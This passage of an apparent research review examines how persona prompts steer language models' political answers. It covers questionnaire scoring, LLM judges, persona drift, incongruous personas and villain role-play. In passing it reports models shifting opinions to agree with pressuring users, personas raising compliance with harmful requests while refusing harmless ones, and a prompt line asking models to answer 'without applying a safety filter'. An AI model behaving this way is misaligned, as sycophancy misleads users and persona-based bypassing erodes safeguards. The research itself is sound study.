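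Real neutral answers are also informative. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4%. A model that usually answers "neutral" has a lot of room to take sides when given a persona, and its displacement will partly reflect that.

Some scales can't distinguish refusing to answer from taking no stance. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put models through political role-play scenarios and rated their commitment to a stance from 0 to 5, with the bottom of the scale covering both.

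### What a place on the political compass can hide

Another weakness of questionnaires is that their scores depend on how their makers weighted the questions. The Political Compass website scores reactions to 62 statements from −10 to 10 on each of two axes, but its scoring method is secret. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, researchers submitted 372 complete sets of random answers to the site and worked out the weights from the coordinates it returned. On 50 held-back sets, the coordinates they calculated with these weights were typically off by about 0.003 points.

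They found that 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one, about restricting monopolies by multinationals, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. Misreading a single economic statement can therefore noticeably shift a model's position. If answers are random, the variance is 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis.

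Most studies ask the questions in one wording and report where the model lands. *Navigating the digital spectrum* used 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other details for each model and persona, and split the variance of the coordinate into two parts:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big]}_{\text{response entropy}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

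$C$ is the coordinate and $s$ is one way of asking. Response entropy is how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and prompt sensitivity is how much its average answer changes with the prompt. In an invented example, one wording gives an expected economic score of −3, another gives −1, and the answers to each wording have a variance of 1. Response entropy and prompt sensitivity then each contribute 1 to a total variance of 2. A researcher who used only the first wording would report a score near −3 and miss the half of the uncertainty that comes from prompt sensitivity.

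In the larger models, setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always gives its most likely answer, left total variation about the same. It removed indecision but made the result more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The choice of language alone often shifted the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

#### The empty center

A model can be assigned a political position even if it ignores the statements. One that always picks the first option, normally "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis. The researchers corrected for such habits by reversing the order of the answers and their labels in different combinations and averaging the results. After this correction, a model that chooses answers by position or guesses lands at the center, as does a model with moderate views.

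The team measured directional agreement and extremeness in individual answers. Directional agreement is the share of answers that lean toward the target position, with 0.50 expected by chance. Extremeness is the share that use one of the two "strongly" options. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored about 0.50 for directional agreement under every persona, although around 80% of its answers were extreme. Strong answers in opposite directions canceled out, leaving the model near the center, which suggests that it was hardly responding to the content.

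Gemma 3 27B's answers, by contrast, became milder without changing sides much. When the researchers asked it to be a centrist, its share of extreme economic answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. A single coordinate can't distinguish this change from one in which a model switches sides on some issues and answers the rest as strongly as before.

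Even if a model understands the questions, there is no universal center to compare its answers with. The test has hardly changed since 2001, and its zero point may not match the average opinion of any public today.

### Multiple choice against free text

Questionnaires remain popular because they are easy to score, but a model's choice among fixed answers may not predict what it will write. For each survey question, Liu and colleagues recorded which of two opposing stances a model preferred in multiple choice and which it was more steerable toward when writing freely. The two matched 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Across all models and stances, the multiple-choice preference explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability ($R^2 = 0.018$).

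The writing test used a persona and the multiple-choice test did not, so the two tests differ in both format and persona. The comparison is good evidence that a model's default opinion does little to predict which personas it can play, but weaker evidence that the multiple-choice format is misleading, since a persona might well affect multiple-choice answers and written statements in the same way.

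The format seems to matter somewhat on its own. In a comparison with matching prompts, *Navigating the digital spectrum* had models write an answer before choosing an option. Ordinary chat shifted the coordinates by about 0.7 points, within the margin of error. When Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shift was 1.9 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social one. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so these sizes are rough.

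Fixed answers may also make models look more steerable than they are. Bućan and colleagues concede that a model forced to pick one label cannot hedge, so mixed reasoning shows up as a clear move in one direction. Free text avoids this problem, but someone has to read it, and Liu and colleagues' models produced 105,000 statements, too many to pay people to read. Miehling and colleagues note that yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to how a model behaves, but that a model used to judge free text has its own biases.

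### Can a model judge the answers?

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 closely matched human annotators on the narrow question of which side a statement supports, with an F1 score of 96.3% on 1,200 statements. F1 combines precision (the share of statements assigned to a side that belong there) with recall (the share of statements belonging to a side that are assigned to it).

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because F1 can be high even for a poor judge when one label dominates. If 90% of statements support the assigned stance, which is roughly the average steerability score of the models in this check, a judge that accepts every statement gets an F1 of about 95%. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4's kappa was 0.81 overall, which is still good. For statements in favor of a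 larger government, however, its kappa was only 0.43, even though F1 was 94.6%.

The sample was also fairly easy, because the researchers left out statements marked as ambiguous and all statements from two model versions that sometimes strayed from the topic. People still found the task hard, with kappa between pairs of annotators ranging from 0.06 to 0.59 depending on the stance.

GPT-4's errors tended to involve statements that combined elements of both positions. One was that undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 assigned it to a supporter of citizenship, while the annotators thought the strict conditions suggested someone who wanted tougher enforcement. A persona with unusual or qualified opinions will produce many such statements.

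Using several judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. Khetan and Khetan chose three judges with different political leanings and tested them on a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced answer. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the balanced answer averaged 15.5. The judges agreed closely throughout the study, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91. If the same leftward offset affects the other ratings, it accounts for more than half of the 24.8 points by which Claude appeared to lean left.

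Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, rely on differences between conditions because a constant bias drops out when one score is subtracted from another. But their three judges agreed less about the differences than about the models' default answers. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.91 for the default answers, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift after a user had revealed both an identity and an opinion. Displacement is also a difference between two scores, so free-text studies of personas will probably have the same problem.

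Judging how well a model plays a character is harder still. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested a more basic skill in judges, identifying who is speaking in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were right about 69% of the time and people 90.8%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared a model's ratings of dialogue with those of one of the study's researchers. On a five-point scale, 94% of the ratings were within one point of each other, but only 64% were identical. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, automated judges agreed on the broad stance of an answer but not on how well it fit the persona.

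This is a problem for fidelity scores such as Moral RolePlay's, where a deduction of 4 instead of 3 lowers the model's score by at least half a point. Yi and colleagues give no figure for how well their raters agree with people. A more detailed rubric may help. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) measured how well judges separate faithful from unfaithful answers, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. On its hardest set of personality profiles, a Llama judge reached only 0.58 when it gave one overall score, but 0.73 when it assessed stance as a separate dimension and 0.76 when it assessed style.

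## How far can a written instruction move a model, and does the effect last?

A written instruction can move a large model's answers to a political questionnaire across most of the scale, but it moves a small model's answers much less. The effect tends to fade over a long conversation, especially when the user keeps asking for ordinary help. It also depends on the instruction's wording, though researchers have compared only some of the ways to write a persona.

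### Five ways to write a persona

Imagine a gardening magazine that wants a chatbot to speak as a columnist who thinks people should give up their lawns. (This is a minority viewpoint in the simplest sense, because few homeowners hold it.) The developer could write the persona in at least five ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | You are an anti-lawn gardener. |
| Description of beliefs, in the second person | You believe that lawns waste water and that every front yard should be a meadow. You hold that neatness is overrated. |
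| Biography, in the first person | I spent every Saturday of my childhood mowing my father's lawn. Ten years ago I let my own go to seed, and I have never missed it. |
| Example answers | On golf courses: "They would make lovely meadows." On weedkiller: "I have no weeds, only volunteers." |
| Source text | An essay against lawns, with the instruction to answer as its author would. |

Given only a label, the model relies on what it already associates with such a person. A description states the person's opinions, while a biography leaves the model to infer them from the person's life. Example answers show the columnist's manner as well as opinions. A source text can supply arguments and factual claims, including false ones, as the Heartland textbook did for the anti-Greta.

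Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared some of these choices on five open-weight models. The personas specified demographic groups but no opinions. Some prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some opened with a short interview in which the person had answered questions about gender and race. The team also varied whether the prompt stated the group or only hinted at it with a name such as Ms. Hernandez.

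Interview-style prompts and names worked best. In all five models, they produced self-descriptions with fewer of the words that set a group apart, such as "heritage" and "resilience". The format also affected which language OLMo-2-32B used. When an English prompt told it to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language. With the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

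The benefit was smaller on survey questions. For the model whose answers were closest to those of real Americans, stating the group in an interview reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Using a name instead did not change the average.

These results concern how well a model represents a demographic group, so they don't show which format would best make it argue against lawns. Varied answers may not help when the persona is a columnist who is supposed to be single-minded.

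### Seven models and twelve personas

Bućan and colleagues ran the largest test of second-person descriptions, using the questionnaire and distance measures explained in the previous section. They wrote personas for four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each at three strengths. The mildest versions used hedged language. The strongest left-wing persona treated all wealth as structural theft, and the strongest authoritarian one saw people as dangerous, sinful and weak.

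In May 2026 they put 70 statements to seven models through commercial APIs, ten times under each of the twelve personas and ten times with no persona. That produced 63,700 answers. They then worked out how much of the variance in the scores came from the persona, how much from the model, and how much from the way a particular model responded to a particular persona:

| Axis | Persona | Model | Combination of the two |
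|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

In this experiment, scores depended far more on the persona than on the model. The models differed mostly in how they responded to each persona, and much less in any constant lean across all personas.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of personas. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because they designed the personas to span the ideological range. They argue that the model's small share is still a real finding, since a model whose answers stayed the same under every persona would have raised it. This is only partly right, because all the shares are fractions of the same total, so personas that spread the answers further apart also shrink the model's share. With twelve moderate personas, the model's share would probably have been much larger.

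An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues supports this reading. As Bućan and colleagues note, it kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire instead. In that audit, the model accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

#### Which models moved most

The models differed in mean dispersion, the average distance that the personas moved them:

| Model | Mean dispersion (percentage points) |
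|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.0 |

On average, the top three models moved about 20% further than the other four. Bućan and colleagues do not claim a strict ranking, because the uncertainty ranges of neighboring models overlap a lot.

Direction made a bigger difference. These are the averages for the strongest persona in each direction, with the distance left measured to the end of the relevant axis:

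| Strongest persona | Distance moved | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The libertarian persona looks the least successful partly because the table places both social personas on an axis from tradition to progress, whereas their texts deal more directly with state power. On a separate government axis, where 0 is full authority and 100 is full liberty, the models started at about 56 on average. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6 and the libertarian persona to about 85.

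#### When a stronger persona moved a model less

Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the strongest version of the left-wing persona than under the middle one. Three of those five also moved a shorter total distance.

Under the strongest left-wing persona, the models chose "neutral" only 1.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% with no persona, so they were not hedging. Bućan and colleagues suggest that guardrails may have taken effect or that the models had reached the limit of what they learned in training, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

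The questionnaire may also be responsible. On average, the strongest persona left the models within 8 points of the end of the economic axis, so there was little room for further movement. A revolutionary might also reject a proposal for higher taxes as too timid, which a questionnaire could score as a shift to the right.

#### Similar shifts in different models

The personas also changed the models' answers in similar ways. For each statement, the team calculated how far a persona had shifted a model's answer, then compared these shifts between every pair of models. Under the strongest personas, the average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.81, where 1 means that ordering the statements by shift gives the same order for both models. Shuffling the statements almost never gave a value above 0.05. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction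 on about three quarters of the statements.

Under the mildest personas, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.46. A mild description gives less indication than a forceful one of how its speaker would answer, so each model fills the gaps in its own way. Overlapping training text or similar default answers could also produce this pattern. For example, if every model strongly disagrees with a statement by default, an authoritarian persona can only move their answers toward agreement. Working from outside the models, the team could not separate these causes.

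#### Asking for two positions at once

In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues gave the models personas that combined an economic position with a social one, such as free-market and progressive. They plotted each model's position under four such personas on an economic-social plane and measured the area the four points enclosed. The area ranged from 10.6% of the plane for DeepSeek to 32.9% for Grok. All seven models got closer to the familiar combinations, left with progressive and right with traditional, than to the other two.

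Grok was among the four models that moved less in the main study, but it covered the largest area here. Any ranking of models by steerability therefore depends on which personas are tested.

A second follow-up used personas that combined economic views with views about state power but didn't mention tradition or progress. Each model's score on the society axis still varied by 32 to 62 points across personas, so the models were filling in opinions that their instructions had left out. A developer who wants a free-market authoritarian persona with progressive views on family life will have to include those views in the instructions.

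#### What the test leaves out

The study's biggest limitation is its forced-choice format, which left the models no room to hedge, so their free writing might have shifted less. The study also used one wording for each persona, one questionnaire and one language.

Three checks covered only DeepSeek, which moved least of the seven models, and the others might have reacted differently. A neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek 3.9 points, while the four strongest political personas moved it 37.8 on average, so prompt length did not explain the effect. When the instructions allowed DeepSeek to refuse, it refused 5 of 420 questions. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 reduced one persona's displacement only from 45.8 to 41.2.

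### Model size and longer descriptions

The makers of most hosted models do not disclose the models' sizes, so Bućan and colleagues could not test whether larger models are easier to steer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested this with eight open-weight models: four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. The researchers gave the models personas for the four corners of the Political Compass and for the center. The persona descriptions were either short labels or several sentences long, with five wordings of each kind.

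Larger models adopted the personas more clearly. Under the libertarian-left persona, the share of Gemma's social answers that leaned in the persona's direction rose from 0.50 (chance) in the smallest model to 0.94 in the largest. In the Qwen models it rose from 0.63 to 0.89. With no persona, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.7 on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. A Marxist persona moved the score to −7.4, and a free-market persona moved it to 6.9.

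Longer persona descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the economic extremes but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that small models cannot connect a detailed persona with each new statement. But they tested only four sizes in each model family, and differences in training could also explain the result.

(They also cite Lutz and colleagues as having found that detailed descriptions work better than labels. That experiment varied the format of the prompt and the way it signaled the group, not the amount of detail, so the evidence on length here comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* itself.)

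One of the prompts included a line that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter." In the chat version of the test, this line moved social scores in the authoritarian direction in all 12 model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. But it made the models clearly better at following their persona in 18 of 48 comparisons and clearly worse in 15. The line seems to have made the models more willing to agree with any statement. A model has to reject some statements to stay in persona, so this general agreeableness can make its answers less faithful to the persona.

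An instruction that changes a model's questionnaire answers also may not change its behavior on other tasks to the same degree. When the same researchers had the models detect hate speech, the choice of persona had a modest effect compared with the model's size and the group under attack. A model told to be the anti-lawn columnist may write fiery columns and still classify readers' letters much as it would under the default persona.

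### Does a persona prompt survive an update?

Companies often replace the model behind a service while developers keep their old prompts. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an earlier measurement still applies after such a change. They used seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version.

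Researchers changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between answers A and B. They measured the preference as log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If a higher tolerance for risk raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, the log odds rise from 0 to about 1, so the persona effect is about 1. If the effect doubles to about 2 after post-training, the attribute has a gain of 2.

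Gains varied widely. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 attribute-task combinations, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. An update can therefore change both a persona's overall strength and the relative strength of its traits. If the columnist is both a cautious retiree and a rebel, the new version may express one trait more strongly than the other.

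The next step was to check whether gains measured in one pair of models could predict persona effects in another. The simplest version of the prediction was

$$\hat{y} = \beta \, g \, x$$

where $x$ is the effect in the new pair's base model, $g$ is the gain borrowed from the old pair, and $\beta$ is a single number that adjusts the overall strength. The team compared this with a cruder prediction that used the same gain for every attribute. The borrowed gains did worse in 40 of 42 transfers, and the difference was statistically significant in 29. A more flexible formula removed the significant losses but brought almost no benefit.

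When the researchers used persona effects in one post-trained model to directly predict those in another, the median prediction scored 0.47, where 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect and 1 is perfect. Predictions made by scaling the effects in each model's own base version scored higher, between 0.62 and 0.79.

Rewording the prompt caused similar trouble. In all six pairs the team tested this way, measuring the gains again worked better than reusing the old ones with an adjustment for strength. Changing only the examples in the prompt or moving the persona to another country often did little harm.

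Zhou and colleagues also warn that apparent similarity can be misleading. The gains before and after rewording had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of the average gain that both sets shared. After the researchers subtracted that average, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.63.

The kind of update may affect how well a single multiplier describes the change in persona effects. In three model families, one multiplier described the step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO much better than the step from base model to supervised fine-tuning. A company that only repeats its preference training might therefore mostly strengthen or weaken its personas' effects by about the same factor. However, DPO often changes the effects less than supervised fine-tuning does, and small changes are easier to approximate.

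It makes sense for someone with a working persona prompt to keep it and repeat the measurements, and the old results can still help. With 64 new questions per attribute, a method that adjusted the old gains using the new answers typically predicted better than reusing the old gains unchanged.

The findings of Zhou and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Bućan and colleagues, who found similar shifts in models from seven companies. But Bućan and colleagues found the strongest correlations with blunt political personas and much weaker agreement with mild ones, while Zhou and colleagues studied subtler attributes in small models. The effect of an extreme persona, such as one that demands the end of all private property, will probably survive a model update better than that of a mild one, such as one that is slightly cautious with money.

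### How a persona fades

Everything so far concerns a persona at the start of a conversation. Persona drift is the gradual departure from an assigned persona as the conversation goes on.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, an early study, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's last message with a test question and used a short program to check the answer, for instance by detecting its language.

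Over 200 conversations, Llama-2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

*Persistent Personas?* extended the test to newer models and to conversations of more than 100 rounds. Luz de Araujo and his colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire, a witch and the murderous computer HAL 9000. In some conversations an interviewer asked about the character's life, and in others users made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon.

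The models' adherence to their characters declined much faster with ordinary requests than in the interviews. The decline was significant by round 7 and never reversed, whereas in the interviews it became significant only in the final rounds. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly. Few real conversations last 100 rounds, so the early decline matters more in practice.

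As the characters faded, the models returned to their default personas rather than becoming erratic. At the start, the researchers identified groups of words that distinguished a character's answers from the default ones, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful hunter Gaston. By the last round, the number of these groups had fallen by 41%. The characters' scores on a personality test also moved toward those of a model without a persona.

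The personas changed what the models refused as well as how they spoke. At first, the characters were more likely than the default persona to answer harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful requests, and the interviews also led them to refuse more harmless ones. For example, after 102 rounds as the teenager Juno MacGuff, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, in character, to give out Minnie Mouse's address.

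The study used fictional characters in artificial conversations and did not track political opinions, but its findings are still a warning for anyone who wants a model to keep a consistent viewpoint. A model playing a columnist with unusual views on lawns may give more conventional advice about them after answering many questions about recipes.

#### What pulls a model away

Models drifted from the default persona in the emotional conversations Lu and colleagues studied, and also when users asked about the AI's self-awareness. They stayed close to it in coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns. Both studies fit the idea that a conversation's subject influences which persona the model adopts, with requests for help favoring the assistant.

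A 15-turn test is short, even for coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) bases its main comparison on a single coding session with 1,242 turns, in which an AI agent took 9,643 steps.

Pressure from a user can also change the opinions a model expresses. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' opinions over five turns of such pressure. Models ended with the position they started with in only 31.5% of conversations. In 44.0% of the conversations where the user took a side, the model started with a different position and ended on the user's side. These were the models' default opinions, so an assigned persona might change sooner or later under the same pressure.

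The choice of measure affects what counts as drift. *SPASM* (2026) repeats questions, such as what motivates the speaker at this stage of life, and calculates how far each answer's embedding is from the first answer's. This detects change without a judge, but a model that portrayed its persona wrongly but consistently from the start would get a perfect score.

#### Attention to the system prompt

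The usual explanation for drift is based on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. For each new token, each of the model's many attention heads distributes weights over all the earlier tokens. These weights add up to 1, so the text added as a conversation grows can reduce the system prompt's share.

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention on the prompt in one attention head of Llama-2-7B. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If length alone had mattered, the share would have declined steadily with every token. Their geometric explanation is that text the model writes stays close to the material already in its context, while the other speaker's words introduce new directions that dilute the prompt.

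This shows that attention and instruction-following decline together, but the researchers call the causal link a hypothesis. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes attention decay as a hypothesized contributor to drift, and says that training models to give agreeable answers may make drift worse.

Two findings from *Persistent Personas?* also limit what dilution can explain. The persona description was always available to the model, because no conversation came near to filling its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. And ordinary requests did more damage than interviews even in conversations with the same number of tokens, so the content of the added text must matter as well as its length.

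#### Keeping a persona in place

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before some of the user's messages, where the user would not see it. They compared this with two methods that intervene in the model's computation. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Split-softmax, their own method, raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to

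$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and reduces the rest so that the total is still 1. If the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to 20%.

Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations. Split-softmax worked better than repetition in early rounds but worse in later ones. All three methods made the model less accurate on a test of general knowledge when applied strongly enough. Repetition also fills the context window, but any developer who controls the prompt can use it, whereas split-softmax requires access to the model's internals.

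These comparisons used a single model, Llama-2-chat-70B, and simple instructions such as the choice of language, so they do not establish how often a developer should repeat a political persona to a current model. *Persistent Personas?* instead proposes giving the model the persona description and only the parts of the conversation relevant to the latest question. This would remove much of the competing text, but the researchers have not tested it.

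Training can also make a persona last. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made personas the most reliably consistent at every conversation length tested, with near-perfect consistency in conversations about education. Models trained only to imitate examples tended to drift.

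## Why are some viewpoints harder to induce than others?

A model that convincingly plays a free-market libertarian may play a left-wing authoritarian poorly, however carefully the prompt is written. Models usually accept the role but then drift toward a more familiar one, such as a typical member of the persona's social group, or an openly aggressive villain instead of a scheming one. Refusals explain little of this, because researchers who counted refusals of political personas found very few.

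### When the group suggests the opposite opinion

Liu and colleagues tested whether stereotypes make some viewpoints harder to induce by using incongruous personas, whose opinions are rare in their own group but may be common overall. They chose three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and women and men. For each pair, they took twenty stances on which the two groups differed most in Pew surveys, and presented each stance with each group and with no group. For example, support for a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is congruous for a liberal persona. The belief that Black Americans are not at all likely ever to have equal rights with white people is incongruous for a white persona, because white respondents are less likely than Black respondents to hold it.

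The seven models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and six descendants of Llama 2, with either 7 or 70 billion parameters. These are the average steerability scores, meaning the share of statements that supported the assigned stance:

| Topic | No group | Congruous group | Incongruous group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
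| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The average gap between congruous and incongruous personas is 9.7 percentage points. Naming a congruous group hardly changed the scores, while naming an incongruous one lowered them. The models argued for the same stances well enough when the persona had no group, so the stances themselves can't be the problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralize from the view most members of a group hold, so that naming the group makes that view more likely to appear even when the instruction is to express the opposite.

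This suggests an easy workaround for some uses. A debate coach who needs arguments for a larger military can leave the word "liberal" out of the prompt, but that won't help a novelist writing about a hawkish liberal.

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 100% on congruous political personas, scored 83.5% on incongruous ones, although its score on gender didn't fall. This political gap was smaller in some larger models. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 26 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11 for the larger one, but in Meta's Llama-2-chat models it was about 15 points at both sizes.

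Steerability also varied with the type of post-training. Excluding GPT-3.5, it averaged 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a better general ability to follow instructions. However, the RLHF models had different training data from the others, so the method may not explain the whole difference. RLHF increased steerability more for stances typical of liberals and women than for those typical of conservatives and men.

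Preference training did much less to reduce the effect of incongruity. Averaged across the two model sizes, the political gap was about 18 points after supervised fine-tuning, 17 after DPO and 15 after RLHF. The models with higher scores also expressed a narrower range of views. In the 7-billion-parameter models, semantic diversity was 0.52 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.43 after DPO and 0.35 after RLHF.

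### Opinions that usually go together

Newer models have a related problem with less familiar combinations of opinions, even when the persona belongs to no particular group. In the first follow-up by Bućan and colleagues, the harder targets were the Faithful Distributist, who is left-wing and traditional, and the Open-Market Modernist, who is right-wing and progressive. On average, the models' final positions were further from these two targets than from the more familiar pairings, by 5.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and up to 12.9 for GPT-5.

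A small part of this is due to geometry. A model that ignored its personas and always scored 65 on both axes (slightly left and slightly progressive) would still be about 3 points closer, on average, to the two familiar corners than to the other two, because that point lies on the line between the familiar corners. The real differences are larger than that, though Gemini's is only slightly larger.

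The questionnaire may also contribute to the difficulty, because some of its statements count toward more than one axis. A hypothetical example is the statement that church charities should replace welfare offices, where agreeing would move the score both to the right and toward tradition. Whether a left-wing traditionalist agreed or disagreed, his score would move away from his actual position on one axis. Bućan and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from a weakness in the models without using a different questionnaire.

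*Navigating the digital spectrum* found a more striking failure with the authoritarian left. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, which followed this persona's social side better than any of the other seven models. Each figure is the share of answers that leaned the persona's way, with 0.50 expected by chance:

| Persona | Economic answers | Social answers |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 |
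| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The last row shows that the model could give authoritarian answers, but it mostly failed to do so when the persona was also left-wing. The other seven models scored 0.50 or less on this persona's social answers. Without the smallest model, which answered at chance throughout, the average was 0.74 for economic answers and 0.48 for social ones.

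Safety refusals don't explain why the authoritarian-left persona is harder to induce. In a version of the test where models wrote out their reasoning, a search for typical refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of this persona's answers to social statements. The researchers leave the cause open. The combination of authoritarian and left-wing views may be rare in training text, post-training may have changed how models express it, or the Political Compass may define "authoritarian" in a way that doesn't suit the left.

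Some of the written answers support the last possibility. Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected "an eye for an eye", preferring rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. The test counts both answers as libertarian. Yet a committed authoritarian socialist could reject racial superiority for the same reason Gemma gave, so the model may have been in character even though its answer was scored as libertarian.

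Another follow-up by Bućan and colleagues used a questionnaire that scores state power separately from tradition. Four of the seven models (GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen) reached the authoritarian-left quarter of the plane when asked to, but all seven stayed on the progressive side of the society axis under the same persona. A test that mixes state power with tradition would probably have scored those four as failing to be authoritarian. However, these models were different from the ones in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, so greater ability could also explain their success.

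On this plane, six of the seven models still came 2.7 to 11.4 points closer to the familiar combinations, libertarian left and authoritarian right, than to the other two corners. Grok came almost equally close to both pairs, but on the plane of economics and tradition it came 11.2 points closer to the familiar corners. The difficulty of reaching a combination therefore depends on the issues as well as the model.

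### Egoists and villains

A selfish or deceitful character is unlike the helpful assistant that developers aim for in post-training. Yi and colleagues suspected that safety training would make models worse at playing such roles, and published the Moral RolePlay benchmark in November 2025 to test the idea.

They started from a large collection of fictional scenes, many from well-known novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. They then picked 200 characters from each level, 800 in all, and told each model to play them as an expert actor:

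| Moral level | Description | Share of the full collection | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Means well but has faults or uses questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Puts own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villain | Sets out to hurt people or cause chaos, like the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

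Scores fell most between flawed characters and egoists, by 0.43 points, while villains scored only 0.09 points below egoists. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Letting models reason before they answered did not help. In the seven models that Yi and colleagues tested both ways, the average villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

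Models often replaced deceit with crude aggression. GLM-4.6 kept the contest between the fairy queen Maeve and the suspicious, strategic king Erawan a battle of wits, but Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match in which Erawan threatened to send her back in pieces.

The lists of easiest and hardest villains mostly fit this pattern. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, while Roger of Conté, an ambitious and deceitful schemer from a fantasy novel, had an average of 3.84. The manipulative Lilith in *City of Glass* is among the exceptions, with a penalty of only 1.89.

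#### Is safety training to blame?

Yi and colleagues argue that safety training discourages traits such as deceit and selfishness, and may penalize deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. As evidence, they report an average penalty of 3.41 for characters' negative traits, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones.

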